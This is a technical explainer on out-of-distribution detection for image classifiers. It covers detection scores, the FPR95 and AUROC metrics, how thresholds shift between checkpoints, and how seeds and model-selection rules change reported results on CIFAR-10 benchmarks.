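# How threshold choice and model selection affect out-of-distribution detection results

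## How an out-of-distribution detector decides and how it is graded

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained machine-learning model resembles its training data. Most of the work concerns classifiers, because a classifier returns an answer from a fixed list whatever input it receives. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and those from another distribution, usually one showing classes the classifier never learned, are OOD. A detector gives each input a score, and if the score is too low, the system can withhold the classifier's answer or pass the case to a person.

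A standard test case uses two collections of 32-by-32-pixel colour images. CIFAR-10 holds 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, birds and trucks. SVHN holds pictures of house numbers. A network trained on CIFAR-10 has no label for a house number, so it will assign one of its ten classes, such as truck or bird, possibly with near certainty. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits, when given random noise, assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. The paper still proposes using this probability to detect unfamiliar inputs, because it tends to be lower for them than for familiar ones, and a detector can use that difference even when the probabilities are high.

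### From an image to a score

A classifier processes an image x in layers. The last layer but one produces the features h(x), a list of numbers describing the image. The final layer combines the features into one number per class, and these ten numbers are the logits, $z_1(x)$ to $z_{10}(x)$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10}e^{z_j(x)}}$$

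The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. A detector uses the logits, the features or both to compute a detection score s(x), where a higher score means that x is more like the training data. It accepts x as ID if s(x) is at least the threshold t, and otherwise rejects x as OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) and *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) both define the rule this way. Detectors differ in how they compute the score. The four scores below are all post-hoc, meaning that they work on a trained classifier without retraining it.

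Hendrycks and Gimpel's score is the maximum softmax probability:

$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x)=\max_k\,p_k(x)$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, go back one step, to the logits:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=\log\sum_{k=1}^{10}e^{z_k(x)}$$

(They define energy as the negative of this quantity and flip the sign before applying the threshold.) The two scores differ because softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy score by 5. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image with a maximum probability of 1.0 and an SVHN image with 0.99. The images' energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11, a much wider gap in which to place a threshold. This is one chosen pair, so it illustrates the mechanism but proves little.

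The other two scores ignore the logits and measure distances between features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of the training images in each class c, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

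$$s_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x)=-\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ discounts directions in which the training features themselves spread widely, so a deviation counts for more where the training data hardly vary. This amounts to fitting a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud to each class. Sun and colleagues tested that assumption on a network's features and found that the classes failed a test of normality. Their own score needs no such assumption. It scales each feature vector to length one, $u(x)=h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and takes the distance to the k-th nearest training image:

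$$s_{\text{neighbour}}(x)=-\lVert u(x)-u_{(k)}\rVert$$

Here $u_{(k)}$ is the scaled feature vector of that k-th neighbour; for CIFAR-10 they use k = 50.

Of the 21 detectors that Krumpl and colleagues compare, seven rely mainly on the logits or softmax outputs, four rely mainly on features from the penultimate layer, and seven combine the two. The remaining three use earlier layers or gradients.

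### Grading a detector by hand

Suppose a detector gives five CIFAR-10 test images the scores 12, 10, 9, 7 and 4, and five SVHN images the scores 7, 6, 5, 3 and 2. (The numbers are invented.) The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts as ID. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts as ID. Both depend on the threshold:

| Threshold t | CIFAR-10 scores accepted | SVHN scores accepted | TPR | FPR |
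|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12, 10, 9 | none | 60% | 0% |
| 7 | 12, 10, 9, 7 | 7 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 12, 10, 9, 7, 4 | 7, 6, 5 | 100% | 60% |

FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. No threshold accepts exactly 95% of five images, so the usual choice is the highest threshold that accepts at least 95%. Here it must accept all five, so t = 4 and FPR95 is 60%. The result is determined by one CIFAR-10 image, the one that scored 4. With 9,000 ID test images, 450 may fall below the threshold, so the result depends less on any single image.

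AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives the usual rule that ties count as half. Five images of each kind make 25 pairs. The CIFAR-10 images with scores 12, 10 and 9 each outscore all five SVHN images, which adds 15 to the total. The image with score 7 outscores four and ties with one, adding 4.5, and the image with score 4 outscores two, adding 2. The total is 21.5 out of 25, an AUROC of 86%. A detector that does no better than chance gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

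AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from high to low. For the ten scores above, this area is again 0.86. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not indicate where the threshold lies.

Sun and colleagues ran all four scores on one CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18 with 94.21% classification accuracy. Against SVHN, and on average over five OOD datasets including SVHN, they got:

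| Score | Reads | FPR95, SVHN | AUROC, SVHN | FPR95, average | AUROC, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | logits | 59.66% | 91.25% | 57.67% | 90.86% |
| Energy | logits | 54.41% | 91.22% | 38.02% | 93.05% |
| Mahalanobis distance | features | 9.24% | 97.80% | 37.94% | 86.50% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | features | 27.97% | 95.48% | 29.15% | 94.55% |

The Mahalanobis score easily performs best on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Its average across datasets is much worse, partly because it accepts 83.50% of the OOD images from Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The choice of metric can also change which score ranks higher. On the network that Liu and colleagues used, replacing softmax with energy improved FPR95 on SVHN from 48.49% to 35.59% but slightly worsened AUROC, from 91.89% to 90.96%.

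These scores are old but still competitive. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports results for 21 post-hoc detectors on a new and difficult set of images. For every network, a score from the Mahalanobis family was the best or within 2.3 points of the best. The lowest error rate of any detector at the 95% setting was 64.4%.

### Which class is positive?

Papers differ on whether "positive" means ID or OOD, which changes what FPR95 measures. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats ID images as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD images the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD images as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID images the detector wrongly flags when it detects 95% of OOD images.

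With the ten invented scores, the detector must reject all five SVHN images to catch at least 95% of them, so t has to be above 7. It then also rejects the CIFAR-10 images that scored 7 and 4, which are 40% of the CIFAR-10 images. The same scores therefore give an FPR95 of 60% under the first definition and 40% under the second. AUROC is 86% under both because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

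Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) warned about this mismatch in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* and noted that some authors never state which class they treat as positive. They listed the first version of OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, among the works that treat ID as positive. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) define OOD as positive in *OpenOOD v1.5*, so the meaning of FPR95 seems to have changed between these two versions.

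Papers still define FPR95 inconsistently. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines it as Liang and colleagues do, while *What Information Matters?* (2026) defines it as the rate at which ID samples are taken for OOD at a 95% true-positive rate. The second definition makes sense only if OOD is the positive class, because if ID were positive, the rate would always be 5%.

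From here on, ID is the positive class, higher scores mean more familiar inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. Several papers report equivalent figures under other names. Lee and colleagues report the true-negative rate, by which they mean the share of OOD images rejected. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports the share of OOD inputs caught when 5% of ID inputs raise a false alarm. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues treat OOD as positive in their own experiments, so their false-negative rate is the share of OOD images missed.

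| Published figure | Positive class in the source | Conversion to FPR95 with ID positive |
|---|---|---|
| FPR at 95% TPR (Liang and colleagues) | ID | none needed |
| True-negative rate at 95% TPR (Lee and colleagues) | ID | 100% minus the figure |
| TPR at 5% FPR (*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*) | OOD | 100% minus the figure |
| False-negative rate at 95% true-negative rate (Humblot-Renaux and colleagues) | OOD | none needed |
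| FPR at 95% TPR (Hendrycks and colleagues) | OOD | impossible without the scores or the full curve |

The last row describes a different point on the curve, and no arithmetic on the published number will recover the other one.

### The choices behind a printed number

Even with the same definitions, the softmax score can give different results on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. After conversion, Lee and colleagues report an FPR95 of 67.5%, Sun and colleagues 59.7%, and Liu and colleagues 48.5%. All three use the same formula and datasets, but their networks are a 34-layer ResNet, an 18-layer ResNet and a WideResNet, respectively. Their training also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate one cause, but it does show how much is decided before the detector sees a test image.

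The first step is to choose a network, which means choosing among trained versions of an architecture as well as the architecture itself. A seed is the number that fixes the randomness of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the images, so two seeds give two different networks from the same training setup. An epoch is one pass through the training images. Zhang and colleagues train their CIFAR-10 networks for 100 epochs, and a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights, can be saved after each one. A validation set is data kept out of training and used to compare these candidate networks. Early stopping means ending training once results on the validation set no longer improve. The model-selection rule is the criterion for choosing among the candidates, such as the best validation accuracy or the last epoch.

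A detector also has hyperparameters, which are settings that someone has to pick because training does not learn them, such as the k in the nearest-neighbour score. These settings can matter more than the score's formula. Lee and colleagues' basic Mahalanobis score gives an FPR95 of 45.5% on SVHN. Nudging each test image slightly towards a higher score and combining features from several layers lowers it to 3.6% on the same network. Both additions have settings that someone must choose using some data. Liang and colleagues' detector uses a similar nudge and a softmax temperature (a number that divides the logits). They tried ten temperatures and 21 nudge sizes, then kept the best pair for each OOD dataset using 1,000 of its images, which a deployed system would not have.

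The threshold is chosen separately. *DSDE* (2024) defines it as the smallest value v such that at least 5% of the ID scores are at or below v. The formula marks the threshold with a subscript for the network, because a different network produces different scores and therefore a different threshold. The hand calculation above took its threshold from the same five CIFAR-10 images on which it measured TPR, but a deployed detector needs a threshold that is fixed before the test data arrive and used on all of them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting it on ID data, or on OOD data that are not used in the final test.

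Each of these choices should have its own data. The right-hand column shows how Zhang and colleagues divide the data for CIFAR-10:

| Choice | Data it should use | CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Network weights | ID training set | 50,000 training images |
| Class means, covariance, stored neighbours | ID training set | the same 50,000 |
| Checkpoint or seed to keep | ID validation set | 1,000 images held out of the CIFAR-10 test set |
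| Detector hyperparameters | ID validation set and OOD validation set | the same 1,000, plus 1,000 images from Tiny ImageNet |
| Threshold | threshold set, with no other use | no separate set |
| Final grade | ID test set and OOD test sets | 9,000 CIFAR-10 images and six OOD datasets |

Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs of 200 kinds of object, supplies both the validation images and one of the six OOD test sets. The 20 categories used for validation do not appear in the test set. This is much cleaner than tuning on the test data, but Zhang and colleagues still use the same validation images both to select checkpoints and to tune detectors.

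Zhang and colleagues sort OOD test sets into near-OOD, which for CIFAR-10 means other photographs of objects, and far-OOD, which includes digits, textures and scenes. Far-OOD sets are generally easier. With the softmax score, AUROC averages 90.73% on far-OOD sets and 88.03% on near-OOD sets. SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, is far-OOD, so results on it probably overstate how well a detector will reject unfamiliar animals or vehicles.

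## Why the threshold moves when a different network is selected

If a team sets a threshold for one checkpoint of a CIFAR-10 classifier and later switches to another that classifies equally well, the old threshold may accept far more unfamiliar images than before, or reject far more familiar ones. This follows from the definition of the threshold.

### The threshold is a percentile of one network's scores

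Write $\theta$ for the weights of the selected network, $s_\theta(x)$ for the detection score computed from that network, and $F_\theta(v)$ for the share of ID inputs that score v or less. The 95% threshold is the 5th percentile of the ID scores:

$$t_\theta=\min\{v : F_\theta(v)\ge 0.05\}$$

If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\theta$, this becomes

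$$t_\theta=\mu_\theta-1.645\,\sigma_\theta$$

OOD inputs, the list of classes and the accuracy appear nowhere in these formulas, but the weights do.

The rejection rate also depends on the choice of ID inputs. Even when the threshold is chosen on a separate set of ID inputs, as Khosla and Gangadharaiah recommend in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques* (2022), the 5% rejection rate is only an average across classes. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Guarrera, Jin and colleagues took the pre-trained CIFAR-10 network from Liu and colleagues' energy experiments and found that the largest logit has a different distribution for each predicted class, so a single cutoff rejects some classes much more often than others. For example, a cutoff that rejects 1% of truck images and 9% of bird images rejects 5% overall if the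 two are equally common, but 7.4% if birds make up 80% of the images. A new checkpoint can also change how often each class is rejected, even if the overall rate stays at 5%.

### Accuracy does not fix the scale of the logits

A classifier's accuracy depends only on which logit is largest. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) write the logit vector as a length times a direction, $z=\lVert z\rVert\,\hat z$. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes only the length, so every predicted class stays the same, but the detection scores can change a lot.

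The simplest score to follow is the maximum logit, $s(x)=\max_k z_k(x)$. Suppose that at checkpoint A this score is normally distributed with standard deviation 2 for both ID and OOD images, with mean 10 for ID and 5 for OOD. (The numbers for all the lettered checkpoints are invented.) The threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is 10 − 1.645 × 2 = 6.71. An OOD image is accepted as ID if its score is at least (6.71 − 5)/2 = 0.855 standard deviations above the OOD mean, which happens 19.6% of the time. The difference between a random ID score and a random OOD score has mean 5 and standard deviation √(2² + 2²) = 2.83. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is 0.961.

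Checkpoint B multiplies every logit by 1.3. The ID scores now have mean 13 and the OOD scores mean 6.5, both with standard deviation 2.6, so the threshold is 13 − 1.645 × 2.6 = 8.72. Accuracy, AUROC and FPR95 do not change. But a system that keeps the old threshold of 6.71 accepts 46.8% of OOD images instead of 19.6%, and rejects 0.8% of ID images instead of 5%. The mistake is easy to miss because the visible symptom is fewer false alarms. The reverse mistake is easier to notice, because checkpoint A with B's threshold rejects 26.2% of ID images while accepting 3.1% of OOD images.

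The argument holds for any change that applies the same strictly increasing function g to every score. The new threshold is g(t), and the detector accepts the same images as before because g(s) ≥ g(t) exactly when s ≥ t.

Multiplying the logits has this clean effect on the maximum logit, but not quite on the softmax and energy scores. Wei and colleagues prove that a multiplier above 1 never lowers an image's maximum softmax probability, so the softmax threshold cannot fall. The amount of the rise differs from image to image, however, and two images can swap places. Take image P, with logits of 10, 9 and eight zeros, and image Q, with one logit of 10 and nine of 7:

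| Score | P at A | Q at A | P after × 1.3 | Q after × 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 10 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.731 | 0.691 | 0.786 | 0.846 |
| Energy | 10.31 | 10.37 | 13.24 | 13.17 |

Softmax ranks P ahead of Q at the start and behind it at the end, while energy does the reverse. Liang and colleagues' temperature scaling relies on the same kind of reordering, since dividing all logits by a constant can improve a softmax detector only if it changes the order of the images. Guarrera and colleagues show that the energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.30 for ten classes, so under energy only images whose maximum logits are close together can change places.

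Distance scores can change even when the logits and accuracy do not. Multiplying all features by a constant doesn't affect the Mahalanobis score if the class means and covariance are recomputed for the new network, because the score divides by that covariance. It doesn't affect the nearest-neighbour score either, because that score first scales each vector to length one. Rescaling only some features, however, can change the nearest-neighbour score. Suppose training triples one feature and divides the final layer's weights on it by three. The logits and accuracy stay the same, but two images with features (1, 0) and (1, 0.2) now have (1, 0) and (1, 0.6), and the distance used by the nearest-neighbour score grows from 0.20 to 0.53. The Mahalanobis score would stay the same in this example because the recomputed covariance accounts for the rescaling, but it would change if the spread of the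 class clusters changed relative to one another.

Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, give a further reason to expect detectors that use features to vary between training runs. A classifier only has to draw boundaries between classes, which come out much the same in each run, but a distance-based detector has to model where each class lies in feature space, often from too little data. Their ResNet has about 2,000 features, so a covariance matrix has about two million distinct entries, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class. They found that distance-based detectors varied more between runs than logit-based ones, which fits this explanation, but left a closer test to future work.

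### Shifted thresholds, changed rankings and lucky picks

Real training never multiplies every logit by exactly the same number, so a new network usually brings more than a shifted threshold. It can also rank the inputs differently. Let checkpoint C give the same ID scores as A but OOD scores with mean 6 instead of 5. The threshold stays at 6.71, because no ID score has moved, yet the false-positive rate rises to 36.1% and AUROC falls to 0.921. Checkpoint D then multiplies all of C's logits by 1.3, so that it has both problems:

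| Checkpoint | ID mean, sd | OOD mean, sd | AUROC | Own threshold | FPR at own threshold | FPR at 6.71 | ID rejected at 6.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2 | 5, 2 | 0.961 | 6.71 | 19.6% | 19.6% | 5.0% |
| B | 13, 2.6 | 6.5, 2.6 | 0.961 | 8.72 | 19.6% | 46.8% | 0.8% |
| C | 10, 2 | 6, 2 | 0.921 | 6.71 | 36.1% | 36.1% | 5.0% |
| D | 13, 2.6 | 7.8, 2.6 | 0.921 | 8.72 | 36.1% | 66.2% | 0.8% |

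Recomputing the 5th percentile fully corrects B and requires only unlabeled ID inputs. It does not help C. On D, it lowers the false-positive rate from 66.2% to 36.1%, which is still above A's 19.6%. The remaining gap comes from D's poorer ranking, and closing it requires a better network or a better score.

The evaluator can also produce a difference by choosing among results. Suppose ten networks all have a true FPR95 of 20%, and the evaluator tests each on a separate sample of about 180 OOD images, which gives the measured rate a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest of the ten measurements will average about 15.4%. The network with that measurement is no better than the other nine, and recomputing its threshold will not change that. On a fresh test sample, its measured rate will be about 20%. If the networks come from different seeds, some of the differences may be real,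 and the chosen network then keeps part of its advantage. That advantage comes from the seed, not the detection method. Szyc and colleagues warn that one could put detectors in almost any order "just by peeking at the seed".

A shifted threshold can easily pass for a worse ranking, and this happens in a theoretical argument by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Average of Pruning*. They want to explain why detection can get worse while classification gets better. In their two-class model, one strong feature distinguishes ID from OOD inputs, and d weak features look the same in both. The best classifier adds up all of them, and the detector accepts an input if the sum is far enough from zero in either direction. As d grows, classification error falls and the share of OOD inputs accepted at a fixed threshold rises steeply. With their settings (noise of standard deviation 1, weak features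 with mean ±0.01), the model gives:

| Quantity | d = 10,000 | d = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error | 7.9% | 0.7% |
| OOD accepted at a fixed threshold of 2 | 25.7% | 89.2% |
| ID accepted at a fixed threshold of 2 | 50.2% | 94.9% |
| Threshold that accepts 95% of ID | 0.24 | 1.98 |
| FPR95 | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| AUROC | 0.666 | 0.613 |

The false-positive rate jumps from 25.7% to 89.2% mostly because the fixed threshold accepts half of the ID inputs in one column and nearly all of them in the other. When the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs in each column, the rate hardly changes. The ranking does get worse, as measured by AUROC, but by much less than the change in the fixed-threshold figures. The same paper's experiments on real networks are more convincing, because AUROC varies sharply late in training while test error is stable, and changing the threshold cannot fix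 that.

### Why training tends to stretch the logits

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Once the network classifies an image correctly, a longer logit vector raises that probability and lowers the loss. Wei and colleagues point out that training can therefore keep lengthening the logit vector after the predictions are correct. When they trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the mean length grew during training for both CIFAR-10 images and OOD images from SVHN.

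Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove a stronger result for a simpler case. They study a linear two-class classifier, trained by gradient descent with no penalty on large weights, on data that a straight boundary can separate perfectly. After t steps its weights are

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t)$$

where $\hat w$ is a fixed vector and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than log t, if it grows at all. The direction of the weights settles down and their length never does. For a detector that uses the size of the output, $|w(t)^{\top}x|$, this implies a threshold that also grows roughly like log t. The classifier converges, in other words, and its threshold does not.

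Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, again without regularization, for 4,000 epochs:

| Epoch | Length of last-layer weights | Validation error | Validation loss | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 12.4% | 0.52 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 10.4% | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 19.6 | 11.1% | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 9.1% | 0.77 | 0.002 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 8.92% | 1.01 | 0.0001 |
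| 4,000 | 27.5 | 8.9% | 1.18 | 0.00003 |

Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the error falls by only 0.2 points, while the last layer's weights grow by a factor of 1.36, slightly more than the factor of 1.3 between checkpoints A and B. If nothing else about the network had changed, a maximum-logit threshold of 6.71 would have become 9.10. That assumption is doubtful because the features keep changing too. The run is also extreme, since most training recipes stop after a few hundred epochs and use weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. However, the logits also grew in Wei and colleagues' network, which was trained with weight decay for only 200 epochs.

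LogitNorm divides each logit vector by its own length inside the training loss, so lengthening the vector no longer lowers the loss. With the softmax score, it reduced FPR95 on SVHN from 50.33% to 8.03%, averaged over five seeds, while accuracy stayed about the same. FPR95 uses each network's own threshold, so a shifted threshold cannot explain the gain. LogitNorm must also have changed how the score ranks inputs, which suggests that logit growth in ordinary training affects the ranking as well as the threshold.

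### What each selection rule responds to

Validation accuracy and validation loss sound like two versions of the same criterion, but they treat scale differently. Take a two-class classifier that gets all of its training images and 90% of its validation images right, and suppose its larger logit always leads the other by 2. The cross-entropy is log(1 + e⁻²) = 0.127 for a correct answer and log(1 + e²) = 2.127 for a wrong one. Here is what happens when all logits grow by a common factor, with checkpoint A's threshold multiplied by the same factor for comparison:

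| Factor | Validation accuracy | Training loss | Validation loss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 0.127 | 0.327 | 6.71 |
| 1.1 | 90% | 0.105 | 0.325 | 7.38 |
| 1.3 | 90% | 0.072 | 0.332 | 8.72 |
| 2.0 | 90% | 0.018 | 0.418 | 13.42 |

Accuracy does not distinguish these four networks. Validation loss is lowest at a factor of about 1.1, where the classifier is right 90% of the time when it assigns a probability of 90%. At larger factors, the loss on confident mistakes rises by more than the loss on correct answers falls. Training loss keeps falling as the factor increases, because the network classifies every training image correctly.

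Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, give the general form. Let R be the mean loss on a set of images and γ the overall scale of the logits. Then

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=D-\frac{d\gamma}{dt}\,\Omega$$

D is the change in loss caused by changes in the logits other than their common scale. Ω is the correct class's logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the image's logits, with the difference divided by γ and averaged over the images. A correctly classified image never contributes a negative amount to Ω, but a confidently misclassified one does, so when γ grows, the loss falls on a set with no mistakes and can rise on a set with some. The predicted labels depend only on the logits divided by γ. Since this is an identity, it holds for any network, and it explains the late stage of training in which validation loss climbs but accuracy does not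 drop.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, begin from a similar starting point but recommend keeping the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling multiplies all logits by the single number that best fits the validation labels. They split validation loss into calibration error, which adjusting the probabilities after training can remove, and refinement error, which remains. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their minima at different epochs, and the epoch with the lowest total minimized neither. Their rule selected a later epoch than raw validation loss did. Over ten runs on each of three image datasets, it generally gave a lower test loss than selecting by raw validation loss, and did so more consistently than selecting by validation accuracy.

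This rule would give checkpoints A and B equal scores, because temperature scaling cancels the factor of 1.3. If the deployed detector also uses the rescaled logits, A and B get the same threshold. But fitting the scaling requires labelled images, and it does not guarantee that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, so setting the threshold again is the more direct fix.

The last column below applies each rule to the six epochs that Soudry and colleagues tabulate:

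| Rule | What it responds to | A against B | Epoch kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best validation accuracy | which logit is largest | tie | 4,000 |
| Lowest validation loss | which logit is largest, and the scale | depends on calibration | 50 |
| Lowest validation loss after temperature scaling | the logits apart from their common scale | tie | not reported |
| Lowest training loss | fit to the training images, and the scale | B, if almost all training images are right | 4,000 |
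| Last epoch | the length of the training schedule | whichever came later | 4,000 |

Selecting by validation loss and selecting by validation accuracy would give two networks from the same run whose last-layer weights differ in length by a factor of two. Soudry and colleagues advise stopping on validation error rather than loss. This is sensible for classification because it cuts the error from 12.4% to 8.9%, but it makes the scale of the weights depend on chance. Epoch 2,000 is 0.02 percentage points less accurate than epoch 4,000, or two images in 10,000, so a slightly different validation set could have reversed their order. Szyc and colleagues stopped training after ten epochs without a fall in training loss, a rule that can let the logits grow long after accuracy has levelled off.

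### The threshold itself has rarely been measured

Almost no one seems to have published how the threshold moves from one checkpoint to the next. Cheng and colleagues track AUROC and FPR95, Szyc and colleagues plot AUROC for every epoch, and *GROOD* (2023) reports the standard deviation of AUROC over the last 15 epochs. All of these figures would be identical for checkpoints A and B, because they can change when the ranking changes but not when only the threshold shifts.

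The measurements of length by Wei and colleagues and by Soudry and colleagues are indirect evidence that the threshold shifts. They make a shift likely but do not establish its size or direction, because the threshold depends on the lowest ID scores as well as the average. If the ID mean rose from 10 to 13 but the standard deviation doubled from 2 to 4, the threshold would fall from 6.71 to 6.42. Measuring the shift directly would take almost no extra work, because computing FPR95 at a checkpoint already requires computing the threshold.

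## Selecting a checkpoint or seed when accuracy is nearly equal

Training the same classifier with ten different seeds produces ten networks that classify almost equally well, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one. Szyc and colleagues measured how much the choice of seed affects OOD detection. They trained ten copies of a deep ResNet on CIFAR-10 and ten copies of MobileNet, a lighter network, on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The copies of each network differed only in the seed. The OOD images came from SVHN and from the CIFAR dataset that the network had not been trained on.

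They ran seven detectors on every copy: the softmax, maximum-logit, energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, and two versions of the local outlier factor. This last score compares how densely the training features surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours, using either Euclidean or cosine distance. These are the AUROC results for the ten ResNets, where the range is the best seed minus the worst:

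| Detector | SVHN, mean ± sd | SVHN, range | CIFAR-100, mean ± sd | CIFAR-100, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 85.77 ± 1.09 | 3.28 | 85.87 ± 0.42 | 1.34 |
| Maximum logit | 84.35 ± 1.51 | 4.76 | 87.74 ± 0.42 | 1.28 |
| Energy | 84.27 ± 1.52 | 4.77 | 87.77 ± 0.42 | 1.29 |
| Outlier factor, Euclidean | 82.96 ± 7.03 | 27.81 | 60.15 ± 3.82 | 13.09 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.30 ± 6.29 | 23.01 | 63.94 ± 6.84 | 21.53 |
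| Nearest neighbour | 76.84 ± 14.89 | 50.02 | 64.27 ± 7.68 | 24.13 |
| Outlier factor, cosine | 70.80 ± 6.30 | 22.39 | 57.76 ± 3.38 | 9.07 |

The same networks had an average classification accuracy of 92.73%, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points. (The paper's text gives 0.31 for the ResNet and 0.27 for MobileNet, but its table reverses them.) Either figure is about three images on a validation set of 1,000, the size that OpenOOD v1.5 uses, so picking the most accurate of these seeds is close to picking one at random.

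The nearest-neighbour score was the best of the seven detectors on some seeds and the worst on others. Its AUROC ranged over 50.02 points and cannot exceed 100%, so the worst seed fell below 50%, the level of chance. More than one seed must have been far from the rest, because the share of OOD images rejected at the 95% setting, also listed in the supplement by Szyc and colleagues, ranged over 46.65 points with a standard deviation of 19.23. That range is only 2.4 standard deviations, whereas nine identical results and one failed run would give a range close to the 3.4 standard deviations found for AUROC.

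The choice of test images cannot explain the spread either. The authors drew 100 random sets of 10,000 OOD images and ran the detectors on each set, keeping the networks fixed. The standard deviation of AUROC across the sets was 0.11 to 0.27 points. The ranking of the detectors changed only for MobileNet against SVHN, where the two lowest-ranked, nearest neighbour and Mahalanobis, sometimes swapped places.

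Against CIFAR-100, the results for the logit scores were much more stable. Energy ranked first on all ten seeds, maximum logit second and softmax third. Energy's average lead over maximum logit was just 0.03 points, far less than the standard deviation of either score, but it led on every seed because the two scores rise and fall together from one network to the next. A lead that small has no practical value, but its consistency shows that the spread of each detector's results can overstate the uncertainty about which one is better. Even on SVHN, the cosine outlier factor never ranked above sixth. The paper's remark that the seed could produce almost any order is more accurate for the nearest-neighbour score than for the whole table.

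### Data splits, implementations and text

Szyc and colleagues varied the data split as well as the seed. They pooled the training and test images and divided them again in ten random ways, keeping the proportions the same. Across these splits, MobileNet's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.50 points, while its maximum-logit AUROC on SVHN ranged over 22.67 points and its FPR95 over 61.53. The ResNet's nearest-neighbour AUROC on SVHN ranged over 11.68 points, much less than across seeds. The two ResNet experiments are not quite comparable, however, because the networks in the split experiment averaged 94.41% accuracy, 1.68 points higher than in the seed experiment. That difference is six times the standard deviation across seeds, so some other setting probably differed as well.

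In another experiment they compared three public implementations of ResNet for CIFAR-10:

| Implementation | Accuracy | Maximum logit, AUROC on SVHN | Nearest neighbour, AUROC on SVHN | Best detector on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | 94.50% | 88.99% | 92.54% | nearest neighbour |
| Type 1 | 93.64% | 80.05% | 93.61% | nearest neighbour |
| Type 2 | 92.91% | 70.13% | 88.94% | outlier factor, cosine |

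The paper describes these accuracies as similar, but they differ by 1.6 points, and maximum-logit AUROC falls as accuracy falls. Some of the AUROC gap may therefore reflect differences in classifier quality. The seed alone can't explain the gap, at least for maximum logit, whose AUROC on SVHN varied by less than 5 points across seeds. A paper that states only that it used "a ResNet" omits a detail that can change the result by up to 19 points.

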